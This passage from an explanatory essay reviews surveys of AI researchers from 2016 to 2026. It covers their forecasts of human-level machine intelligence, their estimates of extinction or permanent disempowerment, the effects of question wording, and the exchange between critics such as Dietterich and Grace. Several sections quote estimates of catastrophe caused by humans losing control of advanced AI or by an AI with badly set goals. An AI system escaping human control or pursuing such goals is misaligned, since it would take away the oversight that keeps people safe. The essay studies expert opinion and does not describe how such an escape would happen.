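The 2016 survey makes this more plausible. When Grace's team asked about HLMI in the same format as the Oxford survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2057. Walsh's experts gave a slightly later date for a much easier milestone. Either the definition had little effect on people's answers, or the list of jobs had a large effect.

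Walsh also didn't report how many AI authors he had invited, so there is no response rate for calculating worst-case bounds. His latest answer options were "after 2100" and "never", which makes his experts' 90% date of 2109 partly guesswork. His main result is probably still right, since the TOP100 and the 2016 sample were also more cautious than the pooled Oxford figure. None of his eight questions was about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, so he had no evidence on the claim in Etzioni's headline.

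### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), nearly all the questions were identical, and the respondents were again authors from the same two conferences. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals for another round. Grace and colleagues published the results of both rounds in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

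| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

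The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves across both formats. The dates in this table come from that average and aren't medians, so 2061 differs from the 2057 mentioned above, and none of the dates is directly comparable to the Oxford survey's 2040.

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the full sample in 2023, so the larger mailing list doesn't seem to account for the shift. The question format still made a bigger difference than those thirteen years. In 2023, respondents who named dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

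Some of the forecasts have already failed. In 2016 respondents thought, on average, that machines were nearly fifty years from doing original high-level mathematical research. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, which put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. AI was solving such problems by November 2026. But respondents in the newer rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, so researchers had apparently been too optimistic about many of those. They seem to have been poor judges of which abilities would come first, which makes it hard to trust their predictions of when AI would have all abilities at once.

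#### Worry about harm

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Such respondents would be hard to place on lists of worried and unworried researchers like those Naam and Alexander made in 2015.

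Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years closer, but the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Samples of different people can differ for many reasons, but these results illustrate why a question about when researchers expect HLMI can't be used to measure how dangerous they think it is.

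The median of 5% has been steady across the series, but a separate survey in 2019 by Zhang and others found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 responses. They had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so it isn't clear whether opinion or wording caused the difference.

In 2022 and 2023 Grace's group did test different wordings for harm. As well as the question about outcomes of HLMI, each respondent answered one of several questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 there were three versions:

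- Future AI advances cause it at some time. The median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- People's inability to control future advanced AI causes it. The median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.
- Future AI advances cause it within 100 years. The median was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

Wording affected these answers less than it affected the dates, but the answers were logically inconsistent. The median probability was higher for extinction from losing control of advanced AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A respondent who says 5% under one wording and might have said 10% under another doesn't have a very precise belief.

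#### Worry compared with other priorities

The share of respondents who called the problem in Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field also rose, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Most still didn't consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

Other answers gave less support to those worried about AI risk. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Seven in ten respondents wanted more priority for safety research, but they were divided on what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 39%.

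### Dietterich's refusal and other objections

Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023. He declined after reading it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He liked some of them, but he thought the survey concentrated on how much people should worry, and he wanted careful analysis of each risk and of policies to reduce it.

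Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of the field, had refused the Oxford survey on similar grounds. Dietterich, by contrast, was a leading machine-learning researcher who had answered it. He also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support alarming conclusions.

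He was right about how people used the answers. Scientific American noted that headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which leaves out the assumption of HLMI. His complaint is weaker as a criticism of the survey's design, because respondents could answer zero and the options included very good outcomes. More importantly, the three questions about extinction weren't conditional on HLMI, and their median answers were no lower.

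Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and thought this drew attention away from problems AI was already causing. A respondent's 5% could refer to almost any scenario, but a question that specified a mechanism would measure only belief in that mechanism. The version that mentioned loss of control also shows that even a brief description can raise the answers.

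Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the group had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, which could skew the sample toward junior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. The missing ethics conferences are a more serious gap for anyone who wants to know what worries AI researchers most.

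Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. This movement aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Funding can affect which questions a survey asks, though not how respondents answer them. A funder who cared mainly about discrimination or labour rights would probably have paid for a different survey.

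### Grace's defence

Grace replied to the critics in an FAQ for AI Impacts in late 2025. She wrote that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each so that more people would answer, including people with no interest in the subject.

The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the word "extinction". Even if the people who left early or skipped a question were the least concerned, the medians would have stayed at 5%.

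Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. If worried researchers had been more likely to answer the survey, most respondents should have had a strong interest in the subject, but only about 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

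This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result. It doesn't account as well for people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and left. Grace estimated that about 15% of the people who looked did this, though they could see only the first three pages before they had to answer. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since many of them must have left because they were busy, so the published median probably isn't far off for people who opened the survey.

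The larger group never opened it. With a response rate of 15%, the worst-case bounds for the 58% run from about 9% to 94%, wider than for any result in Etzioni's poll. Having 2,778 replies makes the estimate more precise for the sort of person who replies, but it can't show what the other 85% think. Grace argued that 15% was normal or better for a survey of this size, which may well be true, but other large surveys would then have the same problem.

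The group looked up details about non-respondents to see how they differed from respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave extinction a higher median probability. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the results more worrying.

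Another objection is that people who say 5% may mean a tiny chance. In a 2023 study by Karger and others, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI as nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also entered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a very small number. Her reply seems right for AI researchers, who work with probabilities all the time, but her group had not tested it on them, and all of its questions on extinction asked for percentages.

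Karger and others asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have good forecasting records, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The question was narrower than Grace's because it had a deadline and didn't count disempowerment, so these results don't directly contradict her 5%.

Grace agreed with the critics that the predictions were inconsistent across question wordings, and that respondents disagreed so much that most of them must be quite wrong. She also admitted that it wasn't clear what "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind, and that literal extinction might be only a small part of them. She thought the figures were rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis, which is close to what Dietterich wanted. They still disagree about whether such guesses are worth collecting before that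 analysis exists. Grace thinks they are, partly because even rough guesses can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Opinion since 2023

A University College London survey had a larger sample and, apparently, the opposite result. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Its subtitle is "Our survey suggests not".

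The two results are compatible. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When Grace's group asked researchers about eleven possible problems in 2023, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. An open-ended question about researchers' biggest worry can show what concerns them, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

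This seems to be the survey that Grace criticised in her FAQ under the name of its lead author, O'Donovan. She noted that it was 53% larger than hers but had a response rate of only 4%. A Tech Brew article (2025) also seems to be based on this survey. It quotes the researchers as saying that the wide range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to support fast development, the opposite of what one would expect if belief in the technology and fear of it went together.

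Grace ran a fourth round of her own survey in 2024, and her FAQ promised that results were "coming soon".

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. Three years earlier, only 35% of Grace's respondents had preferred slower progress.

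The difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much opinion changed, because the questions differed. Grace's group asked about the speed of AI progress worldwide, and a researcher who wanted a handful of leading companies to stop building bigger systems could have been happy for the rest of the field to continue at its current speed. Opinion may still have changed sharply, since AI improved enormously in those three years.
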